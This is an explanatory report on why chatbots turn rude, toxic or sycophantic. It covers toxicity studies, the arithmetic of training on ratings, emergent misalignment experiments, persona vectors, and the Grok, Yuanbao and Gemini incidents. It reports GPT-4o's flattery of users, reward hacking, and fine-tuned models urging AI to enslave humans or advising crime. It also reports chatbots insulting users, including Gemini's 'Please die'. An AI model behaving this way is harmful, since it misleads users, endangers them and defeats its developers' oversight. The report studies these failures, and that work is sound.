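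Models also repeat forum phrases in conversations where they don't fit. In one of Baheti and colleagues' examples, Reddit users are mocking a man who sells diet shakes, and DialoGPT adds, "I'm gonna upvote". That reply is natural on Reddit but would make no sense in a private chat, where there is nothing to upvote. Even within Reddit threads, the crowd workers judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's to be implausible.

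### Offensive output in newer models

Today's assistants go through further training after pretraining, which removes much of this hostility. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared models before and after developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions:

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 20.33% | 98.75% |
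| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, after | 4.67% | 79.26% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but some are higher than the maximum scores it reports for the same models, which is impossible for an average. They make more sense as the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation. On that reading, fine-tuning reduced Llama's unprovoked toxicity by 87% but its toxicity after a toxic prompt by only 36%, so provoked toxicity seems to be harder to remove.

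In other tests, provocation still drew toxic replies from models. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities and other groups, as a stress test. Four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families gave toxic replies to between 33.7% and 39.5% of the prompts. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate real social media users. About 5% of those users' comments were toxic. The models generally stayed civil when they were shown no examples of a user's posts. When the examples they saw were toxic, the models could become toxic too, sometimes more so than the user.

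Models differ widely in how often they produce hate speech. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent each of nine models 1,836 requests for text about 34 groups of people. Half of the requests asked for negative text, and two thirds included wording designed to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no hate speech, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced it 1,253 times. Another language model labelled the responses, and its labels matched human labels in 87.6% of the 900 cases checked.

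A model that refuses every request for hate speech may still be curt or contemptuous with an ordinary user, and this test would not detect it. The models in these studies are also small or fairly old, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading assistants of late 2026.

### Whether some toxic text makes a model easier to correct

One way to keep a model from learning hostility is to remove hostile text before training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering made a model less likely to produce toxic language but also worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has learned toxic language well is easier to correct afterwards.

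Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal numbers, and developers can make a model more polite by pushing those numbers away from the toxic direction. A model has more concepts than it has room for separate directions, so some of them overlap. The researchers measure how entangled concept i is by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

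Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means it shares one completely. In a small model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with that of, say, strong emotion. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also flatten its emotional language.

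To test this on a real language model, they trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text, adding 4chan posts in steps of 5% until these made up 25% of the data. They then corrected the models in several ways and scored the results with Perspective. The table compares clean text with the 10% mix, which gave the best results after steering. Steering adjusts the model's internal numbers as it writes. Lower is better in every column. The last two columns give the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

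| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning on ratings | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
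| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean text before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The difference was large after fine-tuning on ratings and small after fine-tuning on examples. Steered models became more toxic again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, but they were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

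The evidence from steering is weaker than it first appears in the table, because steering of the same strength damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, nearly the same as the clean model with strong steering, which scored 13.33 at 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still much less toxic, scoring 8.19 against 19.82. Fine-tuning on ratings better supports the idea, since it helped the 4chan model far more than the clean one on both tests at almost the same loss.

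Olmo-1B is very small by current standards, and Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment instead of copying their 10%. Developers also have to be sure that the correction will hold, because removing it leaves the ruder model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewrites toxic passages before training. This made models substantially less toxic and barely affected their performance on other tasks, but in some cases it weakened sarcasm and emotional intensity, which a chatbot needs to be funny.

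## How training on human ratings changes a chatbot's manners

Developers usually begin fine-tuning by training the model to imitate good example replies, then train it on human ratings. Training on ratings makes most assistants polite, but it can also produce flattery or provocation if people reward it.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a user writes, "I burnt the toast again," and a rater has to choose between two replies. Reply A teases: "Does the smoke alarm know it's your dinner bell?" Reply B says, "Sorry to hear that. A lower setting might help." Developers train the reward model on thousands of such choices. It gives each reply a score, r, and the usual assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

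P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If both replies have the same score, the formula gives 50%. A score gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model's first scores are little better than guesses. The training program calculates how probable the current scores make each recorded choice, then adjusts the reward model to maximize the average logarithm of these probabilities, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the teasing reply, the best gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.41 and 0 fit the choices as well as 5.41 and 5.

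### From scores to a changed chatbot

The chatbot next writes replies to a large number of messages, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left unchecked, this could push the chatbot towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result under these rules is:

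new P(reply | message) ∝ original P(reply | message) × exp(r / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program multiplies each original probability by exp(r / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the original model was equally likely to tease and to sympathise about the toast, and β is 0.1. The formula raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 to the power 1/β, which here is 10. This multiplies the odds of teasing by exp(0.405 / 0.1), making them about 58 to 1. The chatbot then teases 98% of the time, and users who prefer sympathy, as 40% of raters did, almost never get it. With β at 1, it would tease 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences.

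The starting point matters too. If the original model teased only once in 100 replies, the same training would raise that to about 37%.

In practice, developers usually stop training before the chatbot reaches the best result in the formula. The chatbot also chooses among an enormous number of replies, while the reward model was trained on a limited set of choices and may give a high score to an unfamiliar reply that people would dislike. Exploiting such mistakes is called "reward hacking", and *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that keeping the chatbot close to the original model prevents it only to some extent.

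The single score also hides disagreement. A 60% preference for teasing could mean that nearly everyone finds the two replies about equally good, or that 60% love the joke and 40% hate it. Raters who only pick the better reply don't record how strongly they prefer it. This matters little for spelling, where most people want the same thing, but a lot for jokes at the user's expense.

### Why most assistants are polite

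The same arithmetic makes insults very rare. If raters prefer a civil reply to a contemptuous one 95% of the time, the odds in favor of the civil reply are 19 to 1. With β at 0.1, the formula cuts the odds of the contemptuous reply by a factor of about six trillion. No real training run achieves that, but a consistent dislike among raters has a far larger effect than a mild one. The training works best in situations that raters have judged, which may partly explain why fine-tuning reduced Llama's toxicity so much more after harmless prompts than after toxic ones.

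Polite example replies may make a chatbot harder to push towards rudeness even before training on ratings begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. They steered each version towards several bad traits. Rudeness became harder to bring out once the model had learned to imitate example replies, which the researchers attribute to the examples' polite tone. Malice and flattery became harder to bring out only at the next stage, when the developers trained the model on preferences between replies.

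Companies also reward qualities that raters might overlook. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's published rules, and pleases users. An assistant's politeness therefore reflects company policy as well as raters' taste.

### Training for longer conversations

Some developers reward a chatbot for keeping people talking. Chai Research runs an app where users chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company judged replies by its users' behaviour instead of using paid raters. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

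The chatbot was GPT-J, the model that Yannic Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. Chai used a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made the chatbot's replies bland. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai did not retrain the chatbot on the scores, but selection alone can change a chatbot's manner a good deal. If one draft in ten is provocative and the reward model always scores provocative drafts highest, 34% of the replies that users see will be provocative.

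Chai compared three reward models with the same chatbot working without one. It gave each version to a separate group of new users and followed them for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
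| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 of 1,000 users would have been active on day 30 without the third reward model, it would have raised that number to about 130. The paper's summary also reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better underlying chatbot.

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing users back. Insults may help explain this. A user who answers "What did you just call me?" has sent another message, so the insult counts as a success under the simplest rule, but that user may not open the app again. Irvine and colleagues did not measure rudeness, so this is only a possible explanation, and their figures don't show whether the chatbot became edgier.

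The star-rating results suggest that Chai's users cared more about avoiding bad replies than about getting brilliant ones. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7%. One that predicted whether it would get all four lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance. Developers can also instruct a chatbot to give engaging replies, without any training, as xAI did with Grok.

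### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Though it isn't rude, it is ill-suited because someone who is angry or about to make a bad decision may need a calmer reply.

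OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal does the reverse. If the developer only adds the thumbs signal, with a weight of 0.6, the frank reply still leads by 0.4 points. If the developer only halves the weight of the main signal, the frank reply leads by 0.5. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the two replies start out equally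 likely, the chatbot would give the frank reply 55 times as often as the flattering one after the first change alone, and 148 times as often after the second alone. After both, it would give the flattering reply 2.7 times as often as the frank one.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured users' approval, which had helped to cause it.

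By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to hold back a release. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

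OpenAI gave this explanation a week after the release. It did not say how much weight the thumbs signal had in training, and it gave no comparison with a version trained without it, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also conceded that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

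### How a narrow fault can spread

A chatbot can also turn hostile after training that has nothing to do with manners. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended their 2025 "emergent misalignment" experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was only code, and it contained a security flaw that the user was not warned about.

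The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave humans. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. These percentages include dangerous advice as well as hostility, so they don't measure rudeness alone.

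Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The code alone therefore cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. Someone who hands over flawed code without mentioning the flaws looks malicious, and a model that has learned to write like that person may do so on other subjects.

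OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), supports this explanation. The researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was "Rob a bank." The researchers found an internal pattern that grew stronger in such models. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active during quotations from morally dubious people, including a war criminal and a villain in a story. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. After training on wrong advice, the model seems to have imitated villains from its pretraining text.

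OpenAI produced the same effect by rewarding another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A badly designed reward could therefore spoil a chatbot's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. OpenAI repaired the damage in a model trained on flawed code by training it further on just 120 examples of secure code, which brought its misalignment down to 0%.

The effect is also easy to miss. Betley and colleagues found that models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to respond in the form of code, as in the training examples. Some models that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers when asked this way.

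The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a small experiment that trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers rewritten with frequent swearwords. Two other models had removed any answers that were hostile to the reader, but the fine-tuned model still insulted users. When a user said they were bored, it told them, in cruder words, not to be a coward about it, and then offered to help.

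An automatic judge gave that reply the lowest possible score for alignment, although its instructions were to ignore bad language. The experimenter read the 75 replies the judge rated worst and found only ten clearly malicious. The rest mostly sounded like a person who swears a lot. The experiment used one small model, and one person did nearly all the reading. Even so, it suggests that a developer who wants a chatbot to swear amiably may also get some contemptuous replies.

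### Measuring rudeness inside a model

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* introduced a way to find the internal direction that corresponds to a trait, starting from a description of the trait in words. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to study rudeness. They had a model write one set of replies under instructions that encouraged rudeness and another under instructions that discouraged it. A second model scored the replies, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and clearly showed the intended manner. They then averaged the model's internal numbers over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

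v = average(rude replies) − average(polite replies)

The result, v, is the persona vector for rudeness. Adding a small multiple of v to the model's internal numbers steers it towards rudeness, and subtracting one steers it away. Real models have thousands of these numbers, but suppose one had only two, which averaged 4 and 1 in rude replies and 1 and 5 in polite ones. The persona vector would be (3, −4), so steering towards rudeness would raise the first number and lower the second.

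Developers can also use persona vectors without steering the model. They can check whether a model is drifting towards rudeness during fine-tuning, before it produces any rude replies, and they can look for training examples that would make it ruder.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a vector for rudeness in OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining still made the finished assistant ruder, so fine-tuning had not removed the trait. The vectors for rudeness and malice also changed in parallel during pretraining. The researchers think the two traits may be intertwined in the model, which might help explain how training on swearwords led to insults.

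Steering is fairly crude. OpenAI found that when it steered a model strongly enough to cause misbehaviour, replies sometimes became incoherent or broke off. Gentler steering may work better. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering scored 9.60 on a personality test, against 9.61 for ordinary fine-tuning. That test covered broad traits such as agreeableness, so a chatbot could score well and still misjudge a joke.

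### The cost of trained warmth

A chatbot can become friendlier and less reliable at the same time. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In 2026, *Nature* published a later version with more comparisons and a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

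The warm models made more errors on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on general knowledge, and 7.43 on average. The summaries in both versions of the paper give a range of 10 to 30 points, which makes the typical effect sound larger than it was. In an example on the researchers' Oxford Internet Institute page, most models reply that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response" and treated it as a possibility.

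Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. A warm model is therefore more likely to mislead users who are upset or mistaken, and these users may most need an accurate answer.

Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though one small model did worse on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm had a similar but weaker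 and less consistent effect.

The cold replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, but not rude. The study gives no reason to think an insulting chatbot would be more accurate than a civil one. It also did not test whether users would prefer the warm version despite its errors. Commercial developers may also train their models more carefully than the researchers did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer. They have not yet shown that either method works.

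## How instructions and earlier messages bring out rude replies

Training determines how polite a chatbot usually is, but the text the model receives can change this within a single conversation. That text includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, and sometimes posts or web pages that the software has added. The same model can therefore be courteous in one conversation and abusive in another.

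### How the text before a reply changes the odds

Suppose an assistant insults the user in one reply out of 1,000, a rate that is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy. The odds of an insult are then 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the effect of adding a piece of text to the context:

new odds of an insult = old odds × P(text | an insult follows) / P(text | no insult follows)

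If a sentence occurs four times as often before insults as before civil replies, adding it multiplies the odds by four. Real models follow the rule only roughly, and the effects of different texts can overlap, but invented figures show how quickly modest effects build up:

| Text added to the context | Multiplies the odds by | Odds of an insult | Chance of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
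| A system prompt that permits offence | 4 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| A quoted post full of abuse | 10 | 40 to 999 | 3.8% |
| A user's message in the same tone | 5 | 200 to 999 | 17% |
| The chatbot's own earlier insult | 5 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

System prompts affect replies mostly because developers fine-tune models by rewarding replies that follow instructions. A system prompt can lead to rude replies without asking for insults. For example, an instruction to be blunt makes an opening such as "Come on" more likely, and scornful words are more common after "Come on" than after "Good question".

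When a chatbot answers in a public thread or searches the web, quoted posts become part of its context. The model receives them in the same text as the user's question, so a quarrel between other people can make its answer to a neutral question harsher.

The user's wording has a similar effect, although users can also ask for abuse directly. Even a mild swear word makes an informal reply more likely, because people tend to swear around others who swear.

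A chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones because writers in its training text usually behave consistently. Someone who has just been abusive often goes on being abusive, so one chance insult makes another more likely. An apology adds some polite text but leaves the insult in the context, while starting a new conversation usually removes it.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X, so its context often includes strangers' posts. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI blamed a software update released the night before, which ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

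xAI said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, and traced it to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

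xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the line about tone for making Grok follow earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Such an instruction does little harm in a thread about gardening, but in an abusive thread it increases the effect of every post in the model's context.

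Musk gave a similar explanation. He wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later blamed "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. In June, before the failure, he had also complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", according to Axios. He planned to have a new version of Grok rewrite human knowledge and then to retrain on the result, and he asked people to suggest "divisive facts". These plans gave critics a reason to suspect that xAI had changed the model's training as well as its instructions, but they don't prove that it had done so by July.

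Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. He pointed to a widely shared case in which Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread where nobody had posted anything bigoted before, and several users objected without effect. If he is right, Grok had no hateful tone to copy in that thread, although the line about not fearing to offend could still have contributed.

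Other critics doubted that instructions alone could explain the replies. The blogger thezvi wrote *No, Grok, No* before xAI published its full explanation, when people suspected a single line of the public system prompt. He was very confident that adding that line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he suspected fine-tuning. Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought the cause was probably a badly worded prompt combined with new training data, and that Grok might also have learned to imitate Musk. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected that Grok's public account was already running Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her as saying that a real fix would probably require retraining.

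xAI and its critics could both be partly right. In the invented example above, adding the instruction to an otherwise empty context raises the chance of an insult from only 0.1% to 0.4%. Deleting it from the full context lowers the chance from 50% to 20%. xAI's engineers could therefore have seen a large improvement when they removed the three lines, even if the same lines would have done little in another company's chatbot. But xAI did not publish failure rates with and without each line. It also discloses little about how it trains Grok, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model itself contributed.

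Users reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account did not. If both ran the same model, this is good evidence that the instructions and surrounding posts caused the difference. The evidence is much weaker if the public account was running an early Grok 4, as Ringer suspected. Screenshots aren't conclusive either, because a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as thezvi warns.

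Grok's own earlier posts may have made its later replies worse. It had attacked a "Cindy Steinberg", apparently an invented person from a troll account. According to CBS News, Grok acknowledged the error several times but kept making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. Having a correction in the context was evidently not enough to outweigh the rest of the context. Thezvi suggests that once a model has produced such posts, it predicts what someone who writes that way would write next.

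The episode also caused a later fault. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded xAI's explanation and its fix, a new instruction for Grok to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

### When the user sets the tone

Direct measurements of how often rude users get rude replies are hard to find, because recent studies of tone mostly measure the quality of the answer. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, varying the politeness of the prompt and of the conversation before it. Polite prompts improved the average quality of replies by up to 11% and impolite ones lowered it, but neither effect held across all languages and models. Llama 3 was the most sensitive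 to tone, while GPT-4o mini was less affected by hostility.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) gave three models test questions in tones from very polite to very rude. Very rude prompts generally produced lower accuracy, but the difference was statistically significant in only a few humanities subjects, mainly philosophy and professional law. Accuracy is a poor measure of how polite a reply is, because a chatbot can answer a rude question correctly and still be curt.

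The toxicity tests described earlier provide closer evidence, since toxic prompts drew far more toxic text than harmless ones, but continuing a toxic passage is a different task from answering an angry customer.

In August 2026, TechRadar editor Graham Barlow described what looked like a milder kind of mirroring in *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. He was chatting with ChatGPT about the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were. He says he had written things like "God damn" but nothing stronger. Colleagues had noticed the same change, and he found two Reddit threads about it. Barlow liked the swearing, and ChatGPT had aimed it at a fictional character, so this was not a rude reply to him.

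Barlow thinks ChatGPT was matching his tone. OpenAI had just updated its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Models should avoid swearing by default under the spec, but "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override this. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some bad language. Barlow's explanation is reasonable, but a few anecdotes can't establish it. Nobody counted how often ChatGPT swore before and after the update, or repeated the conversation without "God damn". Barlow says he doesn't know whether OpenAI intended the change.

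### Drift over long conversations

A chatbot's character can also change gradually, a process researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. The usual explanation is that the model gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A 200-word prompt makes up half of a 400-word context but only 2% of a 10,000-word one. The prompt's weight isn't simply proportional to its share of the text, but a long conversation contains much more text that can outweigh the instructions.

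Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and its partners, asked whether models also drift from the helpful character that they learn in fine-tuning. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. For each character, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 replies. As with persona vectors, the researchers then subtracted one average of the model's internal numbers from another:

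Assistant Axis = average(normal assistant replies) − average(replies in character)

A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its normal assistant character. The traits least like that character varied by model and included "flippant", "petty" and "sarcastic", so a model that moves away from its normal character may be ruder.

Other language models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when the simulated user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their consciousness.

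The length of a conversation seems to matter less than the user's latest message. That message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. In one test, a user told the model Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to its normal character. It had consistently helped with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

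Models tended to give harmful answers more often when they were further from the assistant character, but the relationship was only moderate. Researchers had a model answer one question while playing another character, then asked it something harmful. The correlation between its distance from the assistant character and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The choice of character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

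Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. They set a minimum position τ on the axis and correct the model's internal numbers h whenever they fall below it:

new h = h − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, with length 1. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3v, which moves the position up to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. The researchers tested capping with prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

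The bad replies in the long conversations were mostly ill-suited, and some were dangerous, but they were not insults. One Qwen reply to an increasingly isolated user read "I will be with you forever", and a Llama reply endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The study did not measure rudeness. It also relied mainly on simulated users and on models well behind the leading ones, so it is still unclear how far commercial assistants drift.

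### Insults without obvious provocation

Coding kept the models in that study close to their usual character, but Tencent's Yuanbao became abusive while helping with code. Jianghan, a user, had asked it to fix a bug that stopped an emoji or sticker feature from responding to double-clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and added, "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself", according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). Another reply began "Why are you so annoying?" and accused the user of wasting other people's time, as translated by Li (2026) in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*.

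Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording on the social network RedNote on Friday 2 January 2026. The Star's *It's HAL out there* reports that the insults had come twice within two hours. Tencent apologised the next day and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". After checking its logs, it said that the user had done nothing to trigger the replies and that no employee had written them.

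Six weeks later, on the eve of the Chinese New Year, a man in Xi'an used Yuanbao to make a greeting image. He gave it about five commands because he didn't like the early images, which were harmless. In the last one, Yuanbao replaced a wish for a smooth career with a vulgar insult about the reader's mother. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that Tencent this time blamed abnormal output when the model processed multi-turn conversations, and said it had corrected the problem.

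Neither explanation identifies what caused the fault. Tencent called it a "low-probability anomaly", which means only that the company thinks it is rare, and "multi-turn" means that it occurred in a conversation with several exchanges. An industry analyst guessed that Yuanbao had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data. This might explain why the model could produce such words, but not why it produced them in that conversation.

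Repeated requests for corrections may also bring out rude replies because they resemble exchanges in which people lose patience. Both users had asked for changes, the man in Xi'an several times. This explanation is consistent with Tencent's finding that Jianghan did nothing wrong, because even a polite request can make an irritable reply more likely. But millions of people ask chatbots to try again every day without being insulted, so this can't be the whole explanation.

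In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Without apparent provocation, Gemini addressed him as "human", called him "a burden on society" and ended, "Please die. Please." His sister, who was beside him, told reporters that a person alone and already considering self-harm might have acted on the message. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called it an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give, and said that it had acted to prevent similar ones. But the message was clear and grammatical, and Google's description does not explain what caused it.

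Companies can investigate such cases better than outsiders because they have the full context and the exact model. They could regenerate the reply thousands of times from the same context, then remove one earlier message or instruction at a time and see which removals make insults rarer. xAI reported experiments of this kind on Grok's instructions. Tencent and Google have published nothing comparable about these incidents.

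### Rare failures at a large scale

Even if only one reply in ten million is rude, a service that sends a billion replies a day sends about 100 rude ones. A user who receives 20 replies a day would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of seeing one in a year. If one insulted user in 1,000 posts a screenshot, the public hears of a new case about every ten days. A handful of published cases therefore gives almost no idea of the true rate.

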